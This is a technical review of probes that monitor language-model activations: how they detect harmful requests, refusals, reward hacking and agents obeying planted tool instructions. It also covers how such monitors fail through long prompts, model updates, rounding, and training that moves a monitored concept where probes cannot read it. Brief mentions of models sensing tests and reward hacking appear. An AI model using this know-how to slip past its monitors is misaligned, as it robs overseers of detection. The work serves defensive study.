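Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. An engineer who wants to know when a model is drawing on dangerous knowledge can therefore recognise the relevant neurons, but may have to monitor many of them.

Larger models could make the list longer. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. If language models divide up "weapons" in the same way, a small model's single neuron for the whole category would be replaced in a large model by several specialised ones. An alarm that still monitored one neuron would then cover only one kind of weapon.

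### Sparse features against dense probes

The usual alternative to reading neurons is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so only a few dozen or a few hundred are active on a typical token. In the two-neuron example, a dictionary with three entries could give baking, football and weapons one feature each. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. If either method recovered the model's concepts correctly, an alarm could read a single feature and be as simple as a one-neuron tripwire, without confusing concepts that share neurons.

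Sparse features have been disappointing in tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes on sparse features had no advantage over standard logistic regression probes across 113 classification tasks. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in Gemma-2 models and found that a probe on sparse features was less accurate than one on the full residual stream. The sparse probe put large weights on a handful of features and almost no weight on the rest. The full probe had many small weights and no outliers. This would be expected if the information is widely spread, but a fitting method that discourages large weights can produce the same pattern.

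Sparse features don't clearly beat neurons either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested learned features and a layer's most active neurons on the same 113 tasks. The neurons did as well as or better than the features from all eight transcoders, which covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. One reason is that many learned features are close copies of neurons. In layers two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, between 58% and 83% of feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. Such a feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, so it was in effect the same neuron with a higher threshold.

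The learned features that don't match a neuron have a different weakness because they depend on the training run. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dictionaries of a million features from different random starting points. Only 22,000 features had a close match in another run, and these made up 13.7% of activations. This weakens the claim that the alarm detects one of the model's own concepts, though a feature can still be useful for monitoring because an engineer can keep the dictionary fixed.

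Transcoders did beat neurons at recognising particular two-word phrases, and the comparison shows how AUROC can mislead. The best neurons for 1,500 phrases had an average AUROC of 0.988. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski checked which text in a large sample of web pages activated each chosen neuron most strongly, it contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the transcoder features. The neurons evidently responded to something that accompanies the phrase but also occurs without it. A test set with many examples of the phrase hides this problem, but in ordinary text, where any given phrase is rare, most strong activations would be false alarms. Unsafe requests are rare too, so an engineer should check what activates a narrow monitor in normal traffic before trusting its AUROC.

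### What a wider monitor gains

If the signal for a concept is present in many neurons, combining them helps because their errors partly cancel. A simple model shows how much. Suppose each neuron's activation is higher in unsafe cases by d times the size of its random variation, and that the variation of any two neurons has correlation ρ. Averaging k neurons gives a separation D between unsafe and safe cases, with

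D² = k d² / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], and AUROC = Φ(D/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The table uses d = 0.5, a weak signal.

| Neurons averaged | AUROC if errors are independent | AUROC if errors have correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 1.000 | 0.87 |

If their errors are independent, 64 poor neurons make an almost perfect monitor, but if they share errors even slightly, D² can never exceed d²/ρ, and the first 16 neurons provide most of the benefit. A fitted probe can do better than this average by giving a negative weight to a neuron that carries no signal but shares the others' errors, which subtracts some of those errors. This is one advantage of a full-layer probe over a short list of the neurons that respond most to unsafe requests, which would never include such a neuron.

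Probe accuracy on real models also flattens as features are added, though rather late. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, gave their sparse probes 1,024 features because, in earlier tests on more than 100 datasets, accuracy kept improving with the number of features and began to level off only at around 512. That is far more than the one clean feature per concept that motivated sparse dictionaries.

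A shortage of labelled examples of the behaviour is the main limit on how many neurons a probe can use. A full-layer probe has thousands of weights to fit, and developers may have only a few confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes under a similar shortage, for spam in Gemma-2-9b and for dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. For spam in text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, the gain in AUROC shrank to 0.012, and the probes caught slightly fewer cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. Plentiful safe data can therefore partly make up for scarce unsafe data, but mainly when future unsafe cases resemble the few already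 found.

Developers can also build detectors from neurons without labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a similarity search chose neurons from their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. A developer could use such a detector for a danger nobody has yet observed, then replace it with a wider probe once there are cases to train on.

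### When redundancy helps

Redundancy makes ablation results hard to interpret, but it helps a monitor that only reads activations. If a network stores the same information in many places, the monitor can read it from any of them.

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) tested for redundancy in ResNet50, an image network, by training a classifier on randomly chosen neurons from a layer and comparing it with a classifier trained on the whole layer. On a variety of tasks, many different random subsets did about as well as the full layer if they were large enough. In a version of the network trained to resist deliberately altered images, a random 10% of the layer's neurons was more than 90% similar to the whole layer on a standard measure.

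The effect varied widely with the training method and task, so nobody can assume it will appear in a new model. There is some evidence of it in language models, where random sets of neurons detected tool misuse almost as well as selected sets. The two-word phrases are evidence against it, since hardly any neuron represented one. This kind of redundancy is probably more common for broad properties that affect much of the model's processing. If only one neuron carried a rare, specific piece of dangerous knowledge, a random sample of a tenth of its layer would miss that neuron nine times out of ten.

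Where redundancy does exist, an engineer can fit separate monitors to several non-overlapping sets of neurons, so that a fault in one set leaves the others working. This protects against errors that affect the neurons separately, but much less against a request that reaches the unsafe answer by an unfamiliar route, because every copy of the usual signal may then be missing at once. Such a loss is an extreme form of the shared error in the table, and adding neurons doesn't average it away.

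### More than one direction for refusal

A wide probe still reads only one weighted sum, and a safety concept may need more than one. Son and colleagues found that safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge shift the residual stream in similar directions. They also split each shift into a part common to both kinds of refusal and a specific part at right angles to it. At the layer where the two shifts are most similar, the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39, where the whole shift has length 1. These lengths are not separate evidence, because they follow from the cosine similarity c of the two shifts. The common part always has length √[(1 + c)/2].

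The transfer tests are more informative. The probe trained on safety refusals recognised most of the knowledge cases, but the one trained on knowledge refusals got only 58% to 63% of the safety cases right, when guessing would give 50%. Yet the knowledge probe was the better of the two on its own kind of refusal, with an accuracy of about 95%.

A small example shows how a probe can transfer badly between two such similar directions. Suppose knowledge refusals shift the stream by (0.93, 0.35) and safety refusals shift it by (0.93, −0.35), so the cosine between them is 0.75. If ordinary prompts vary a lot along the first axis and little along the second, the most accurate probe for knowledge refusals will rely mostly on the second. It will then score safety refusals lower than ordinary prompts, even though the larger component of the two shifts is identical. So neither similar average directions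 nor high accuracy on the cases a probe was trained for guarantees that the probe covers both kinds of refusal.

The 2024 finding that one direction controls refusal is compatible with this. Adding a vector can make a model refuse for any reason, while different reasons for refusing produce different activation patterns. A monitor relies on these patterns, and harm probably produces several too, since the neurons behind refusals of suicide prompts only partly matched those for harmful prompts in general. An engineer can fit a probe to each kind of harm and raise an alarm if any probe passes its threshold, but the probes' false alarms add up.

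### The strongest tokens

Probes also have to combine readings from different positions in an input, and the useful signal is concentrated in surprisingly few of them. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scored every token by how strongly its activations pointed along a concept's direction. The concepts included objects in photographs, where a token is a small patch of the image, and emotions in text.

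Most tokens that belonged to a concept were hard to tell from tokens that did not. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that threshold. Goldberg and colleagues therefore used only the highest scores. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of detections that are right, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On a standard collection of photographs, using the strongest tokens gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model. For emotions in text, the figures were 0.45, 0.28 and 0.25. Including tokens from beyond the top 5% to 10% made detection worse.

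Their explanation is that some attention heads both look for a concept and write more of it. In an idealised version of such a head, the gap between two tokens' scores grows at each layer by a factor of

1 + λγV,

where γ is how strongly the head looks for the concept, λ is how strongly it writes it, and V measures how much the scores vary among the tokens it attends to. If the factor stayed at 1.2, a gap would grow two and a half times over five layers. When a few tokens score far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest, so those tokens pull away. After enough layers, attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the leaders fade.

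The same pattern appears in single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly are about as coherent as those for a learned feature, but the set becomes noticeably more mixed when it includes texts that activate the neuron more weakly. A high threshold therefore reduces false alarms but misses unsafe requests that produce only a moderate signal.

If a monitor reads only the strongest token, its threshold also has to depend on the length of the text. If 2% of unrelated tokens pass a threshold independently of one another, a harmless text of 100 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one that passes. To keep false alarms to 2% of such texts, the threshold would have to be high enough that only about one unrelated token in 5,000 passes. For texts of 8,000 tokens, it would have to be about one in 400,000. Real tokens are not independent,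 so the numbers will differ, but a threshold that works on short prompts will give too many false alarms on long ones.

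## How internal monitors perform in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run probes on requests to their main models, and both published their designs in January 2026. The results show what a monitor can do in practice, but nearly all of them concern harmful requests from people, and there is much less evidence on misconduct by the model itself. Monitors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them, for instance because the developer has updated the model or because a monitor that scored well in tests doesn't produce usable alarms.

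### From a Gemini prompt to an alarm

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work because both involve many of the same questions. The probes read only the request, so they can detect a dangerous prompt but not whether the model is about to comply with it.

As Gemini 2.5 Flash processes a prompt, the probe takes one vector per token from the residual stream at a single layer near the middle of the network. A small MLP transforms each vector, and two weighted sums then produce a value v, which is high if the token looks like part of an attack, and a weight α, which sets how much the token counts. The method for combining these numbers into one score for the whole prompt determined whether the probe succeeded or failed on long inputs.

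Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. To test the probes at that scale, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of code. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

Averaging a monitor's scores over all tokens fails when a short harmful request is in a very long prompt. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request score 9 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 4 in a 20-token prompt but −0.9999 in a million-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but it has the same problem in longer prompts. If each of the ten tokens has a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 1% in a prompt of a million.

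The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests looks at ten neighbouring tokens at a time:

window score(t) = Σ α(j)v(j) / Σ α(j), for j = t − 9 to t,

prompt score = the highest window score.

Text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute the request. The table compares this design with three older ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify each request.

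| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Peak of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
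| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The peak of a moving average catches nearly all the long attacks, but it often raises false alarms on long texts, as monitors that use only the strongest tokens usually do. Another variant, which took the single highest token for each of 20 attention heads, raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe largely avoids these false alarms.

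The selected probe did much worse on other tests, missing a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of the requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the disguised requests. No design was best on every test.

Google DeepMind used these findings in the probes it now runs in Gemini. The deployed probes are not exactly described in the paper, so the paper's error rates apply to the research versions.

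### A cheap probe and a slower classifier

At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, the selected probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary coding prompts. That is too many to block, but few enough to check with a classifier that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore set two thresholds. The system uses the probe's classification when the score falls below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model for classification.

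The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so cost is a stronger reason than accuracy to combine them. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a better overall error score than every probe, although the paper also says that one version of the probe outperformed every language model.

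A second stage cannot correct attacks that the probe confidently dismisses. The miss rate of the pair is

miss rate = share of attacks the probe dismisses + (share it passes on × the classifier's miss rate on those).

If the probe dismisses 3% of attacks and passes 20% to the classifier, which misses a tenth of those, the two together miss 5%. Even a perfect classifier would leave the 3% undetected, because it never sees the attacks the probe dismisses. Lowering the probe's threshold reduces these misses but sends more traffic to the classifier.

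### Reading every layer of Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probe for detecting when Claude helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads all of Claude's layers and checks the answer as Claude writes it. It judges the whole exchange because some harmful answers look innocent without the request that prompted them.

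At each token, the researchers join the activations from every layer into one vector and apply a single linear probe to it. They average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and use a similar moving average in deployment. They flag an exchange if the average passes the threshold at any point. The two companies therefore combine token scores in much the same way, taking a short average to suppress isolated spikes and then using the highest value.

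Training such a probe raises a problem, because the labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and the probe should not learn to flag them. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each position's error by

weight(t) = exp[z(t)] / Σ exp[z(s)], with the sum over all positions s,

where z is the averaged score. If z is −3 in the harmless opening and 3 once the harm appears, the two positions have weights of about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the moment when the probe comes closest to a false alarm.

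The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to extract dangerous information. When the probe read every layer and its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The probe consistently did worse when it read fewer layers. The probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

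The extra layers can't add information beyond what is in the text, but they may make more of that information usable. A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum can extract, and different signs of harm may be easiest to extract at different depths. More readings also give errors more chance to cancel out. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

The probe needs little computing power. In the paper's example of a model with 46 layers, an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion weights. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The tests also cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, so they do not show whether the probe would work on prompts as long as those on which the earlier Gemini designs failed.

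In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. This works better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
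|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell by a large amount, but the system with the probe refused more requests, at 500 per million compared with 360 for the two classifiers in sequence. The apparent gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe and five in 569,000 against the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, they would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

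### Misconduct by the model itself

Developers can write harmful requests themselves or pay people to write them, but they have no comparable supply of examples in which a model deceives its users or developers.

To label a false statement as a lie, researchers need evidence that the model had the right answer available and gave a different one anyway, because a mistaken model may write the same sentence. They can create such cases by instructing or training a model to lie, but a probe fitted to those examples may learn to recognise the instruction or the training instead of the deception. Genuine cases are rare, and researchers can label only those that somebody has caught, so the data lack the best-hidden cases, which matter most.

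Staged tests are also less reliable if the model can recognise them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6 found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though it had not written this. A probe that separates honest from dishonest answers in a staged test may succeed partly by detecting signs that the situation is artificial.

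Most available tests therefore use narrower forms of misconduct that researchers can identify from what the model does. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, perhaps by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it in real time. A monitor can use such a signal to raise an alarm whether or not the model "knows" anything in the everyday sense.

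*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives more detailed results for agents, which are models that act by using tools. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a tool returns text with a hostile instruction planted in it. A probe read one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights just after the planted text arrived and before the agent acted on it, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The benchmark labels each run by what the agent did, which requires no judgement about its intentions.

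Gao also built a monitor that used only the visible text, including forecasts from a larger Qwen model. Over whole cases, its AUROC was 0.79. The main activation probe's was 0.80, both alone and combined with the text monitor, so the activations added little, if anything, in this test. In principle they cannot add information, since the model computes them from the same text, but a probe may extract it with less computation. On another task, predicting whether a Llama model would refuse a request, the activation probe clearly outperformed the text monitor.

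### Good rankings and poor alarms

The same experiment shows that a monitor can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. A second version of the probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. Gao set its threshold on separate data to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. The main version caught two of the 38.

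A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 can still miss every unsafe attempt when the false alarm rate is kept low. If 8% of safe attempts scored above every unsafe one and the other 92% scored below every unsafe one, the AUROC would be exactly 0.92, but any threshold with a false alarm rate under 8% would catch no unsafe attempts.

The monitor's task was harder because Gao counted false alarms by case rather than by attempt. The agent tried each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor. False alarms accumulate over attempts as they do over the tokens of a long text. If errors are independent, a rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% over ten safe attempts and 64% over twenty. An agent that takes many steps to finish one task has the same problem, because each step can set off a false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole task low, an engineer has to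 raise the threshold, and the monitor then misses more unsafe cases. Ten attempts per case is a stress test, so the figures do not apply to an agent that runs each task once.

A threshold's false alarm rate can also change on new tasks. Gao set thresholds to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but the rate was 18.7% with the main activation probe and 20% when the probe was combined with the text monitor. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the new cases probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

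Setting a threshold requires enough safe examples. If none of 59 independent safe cases exceeds a threshold, an engineer can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. In a second test, with an agent working in a web application, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for this purpose and so set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87. Counting each of the agent's steps as a separate example would have made the data look sufficient without adding any independent cases.

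The results were better on simpler tasks. The best monitor detected 64% of high-stakes requests with a 5% limit on false alarms and 74% with a 10% limit. For upcoming refusals, it detected 72% and 78%. Its AUROCs on the two tasks were 0.96 and 0.93. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao also trained a probe to perform well at low false alarm rates. This lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% limit made detection worse. The monitor with the highest AUROC is therefore not always the best at a given false alarm limit, and training for that limit does not always help.

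### Monitors that go stale

Developers often update a model after fitting a monitor to it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a particular kind of data) or quantise it (store its weights in fewer bits so that it needs less memory). *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested both kinds of update on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The probes fitted to the original models tested for four things: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a request that resembles a dangerous one is actually unsafe.

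Quantisation did little damage to the probes, but fine-tuning did much more. After quantisation, between 0.8% and 3.3% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, depending on the type of quantisation, and none fell below 0.70. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% lost at least 0.05, and about one in seven fell below 0.70. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that had already been quantised. These percentages cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update, but many are closely related, and the evidence comes from two small models and a few fine-tuning runs.

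How often the probes degraded also depended on what they detected. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those for unsafe requests with harmless lookalikes. The last group stayed fairly stable even though one of the updates directly trained the model's refusal behaviour. An engineer therefore cannot tell which monitor will fail from the subject of the new training data alone.

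The drop in AUROC again understates how much worse the probes work as alarms. For harmful requests, the typical probe's AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of those requests it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

In most cases, the information was still in the stream after fine-tuning. Refitted probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC in the cases Duan checked. For example, suppose harmful requests shifted the stream by (1, 0) before fine-tuning and by (0.6, 0.8) afterward. The signal from the original probe, with weights (1, 0), would fall from 1 to 0.6. Refitting the probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) would restore the signal to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

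Stale probes can also be repaired without the labelled examples that refitting needs. Duan ran the old and new versions of a model on the same unlabelled prompts and learned a map A that turns the new activations, h, into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then takes A·h as input instead of h. This repaired all 111 stale combinations in the test by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half the lost AUROC. Many recovered much more. The probes for harmful requests, for example, returned to an AUROC of about 0.96, slightly above their original level.

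Some monitors can also be transferred between models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, using activations from all layers. A probe fitted to these angles can run on a different model without new labels, even if the models differ in size, because the reference examples stay the same. On average, such probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a probe that scored 0.90 on its own model would score about 0.84 on another. They also held up better than ordinary probes when models were updated. But they sometimes failed on a new model even though a probe fitted to that model worked well, so a transferred monitor needs testing before anyone relies on it.

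These updates are a mild version of the problem because they didn't reward the model for lowering the monitor's score. Fine-tuning still damaged about half of the monitors without producing any visible error. Rerunning the tests after every weight change would catch this damage, and Duan found that information available before an update could help predict which monitors to check first.

### Rounding errors and different answers

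A monitor's readings can vary even when the weights stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests the server processes together, and the amount of rounding depends on the number format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on sentiment and spam probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

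When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed between runs. No probe's overall accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Rounding errors at this stage matter only for inputs very close to the threshold.

Once the model starts writing, a small rounding difference can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards may then be different. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the number of requests processed together changed the first token in 2.1% of cases. By the twentieth token, the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of cases. Where the sampled tokens had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched. Much of this change comes from the probes reading different text, rather than from probe error.

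Khatri did not test safety monitors, so the rates may differ for them. If an engineer investigates an alarm by rerunning the request on another server, the model may produce a different answer, and the monitor may be right not to flag it. To check the original alarm, the engineer has to keep the original answer and run the monitor on that text. With a 32-bit format, no verdicts changed in these tests across 201,960 comparisons where only the number of requests varied, but that format takes more computing resources.

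### Turning activations into text

All the probes described so far look for something their designers chose in advance. Anthropic is also developing tools that describe a model's internal activity in words, which could reveal problems that nobody thought to label.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are one example. Each consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation from the residual stream into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The second copy cannot restore important information missing from the description, so training favors descriptions that include the activation's main content. This requires no labels for deception or any other concept.

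The weakness is that the same training objective rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or that a person would interpret correctly. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training progressed, and they checked their main findings with other methods. That kind of checking is too slow for a monitor that runs on live traffic. The monitor also has to generate and interpret text, which takes far more computation than a weighted sum.

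In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic wants to monitor activations directly despite such difficulties. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing down the steps. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If the trend continues, models could misbehave more often without leaving any sign in the text, and developers would have to look for it mainly in the activations.

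In the 3 December 2026 update, Lindsey concludes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. For now, a developer can use written descriptions of activations to find problems that other checks miss, but finding none this way is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

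## What training does to a monitored representation

Some training rewards the model for a lower alarm score, unlike the fine-tuning that made some monitors less reliable. For example, a developer with a good probe for harmful answers may add its score to the training loss, hoping the model will learn to behave better. But the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

### Two ways to lower a score

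Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability p. The probe gives a compliant answer a score of a and a refusal a score of 0, so the average score is p × a. With p = 0.5 and a = 4, the average is 2. If training cuts p to 0.1, the average falls to 0.4. It also falls to 0.4 if the model complies as often as before but its activations shift so that a compliant answer scores only 0.8. For small changes,

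change in average score ≈ a × (change in p) + p × (change in a).

The first term is a change in behaviour, and the second is a change in the activations that the probe reads. The loss contains only their total, so it does not favour changing the behaviour over changing the activations.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026) derives the same split for any model that generates text. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, a developer can drop the second term by treating the probe's score as a fixed number, like a grade from an outside judge. Gradients then do not pass through the probe, so training does not directly optimize the activations for the score. The activations can still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both them and the answers. A stricter method is to compute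 the score on a frozen copy of the original model. Training can then affect the copy's activations only by changing the text it reads.

Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour, because doing so would teach the model to defeat those signals and developers would lose them when they needed them most. Whether and how completely this happens depends on what training does to the representation.

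### How a removed concept grows back

Fel and colleagues work through a case simple enough to solve by hand. A network predicts y from a core feature c, such as the shape of a bird, and an unwanted feature u, such as the background of the photograph. The features are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. The first layer computes z = Wx from the input x = (c, u), and the output layer computes w·z.

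Once the network has learned to use u, the researchers find the unit vector a that represents u in z. They then remove the component of z along a, so the output layer receives h = Pz, where P = I − aaᵀ. Training continues with P fixed. This is the limit of a very strong penalty, since a probe that reads h along a now gives the same score for every input.

Let δ be the prediction error, w·h − y, and let E denote an average over the data. For a squared loss, gradient descent changes the first layer at the rate

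dW/dt = −(Pw) E(δx)ᵀ.

The column of W that represents u, written W(u), therefore changes at the rate

dW(u)/dt = −(Pw) E(δu).

Pw has no component along a, so the old encoding, the part of W(u) along a, never changes. Any new encoding grows along Pw, the direction through which the output layer already reads the core feature.

The speed depends on how useful u is. Let β be the coefficient of u in the best linear prediction of y. Immediately after the projection, the prediction lacks the term βu, so E(δu) = −β and

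dW(u)/dt = β Pw.

The output's reliance on u, which the projection had reduced to zero, starts to grow at the rate β‖Pw‖².

For example, let y = 2c + u, where the first hidden unit represents c and the second represents u, and let w = (2, 1). Projecting out the second unit gives Pw = (2, 0), and β is 1. W(u) starts at (0, 1), and one training step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes it to (0.02, 1). The second entry is the frozen encoding, which no later layer can access. The first unit now carries c + 0.02u, so the output includes 2 × 0.02u = 0.04u, which is 4% of the original reliance on u. With further training, this reliance grows until the network uses u as much as it did before the projection.

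If β were 0, there would be no growth. The pressure to rebuild the concept comes from how much using it could still lower the task loss, and a more precise projection would not reduce that pressure. By this reasoning, a monitored concept is most likely to move when it helps the model earn its reward.

The new encoding also shares a hidden unit with the core feature, so projecting out that encoding would remove c too. In a network with a residual stream, training pushes every block before the projection in a similar way, and the concept can return through any of them.

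Fel and colleagues saw a mild form of the same effect in a language model with 7 billion weights, although real penalties are weaker than a projection and real networks are not linear. When they penalised the model's reliance on a direction for sycophancy, that direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe remained perfect throughout training.

### Relocation, erasure and nonlinear re-encoding

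The concept can also disappear from a layer or survive there in a form that no linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues observed all three outcomes in an image model trained to distinguish land birds from water birds. The background always matched the kind of bird in the training photographs, so the model could succeed by using only the background. The researchers penalised the model for relying on the direction that separated water backgrounds from land ones.

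When the penalised direction was held fixed, the encoding of the background moved to a new direction. Recomputing the penalised direction every 50 steps tracked this movement. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

Erasure occurred when the penalty was the product of two quantities, the output's sensitivity to the background direction and the activation along it. The model could satisfy this penalty by reducing either quantity to zero. In some runs, it stopped representing the background at the penalised layer, and even a new nonlinear probe could not recover it. The probe's failure is good news here, because later layers can't use information that is no longer there. But an engineer who sees only that a probe has failed cannot tell erasure from the other two outcomes.

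When the researchers used a method that removes every linear trace of a concept, the model re-encoded the concept nonlinearly. At the layer where they applied the method, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

A small example shows how information can be invisible to every linear probe and still be usable. Let u and c each be 1 or −1, and suppose a layer stores c and the product uc. When u is 1, the layer's activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When u is −1, they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so no weighted sum separates them on average. Yet the next layer can recover u exactly as

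u = ½(|c + uc| − |c − uc|),

which takes four ordinary neurons, two for each absolute value.

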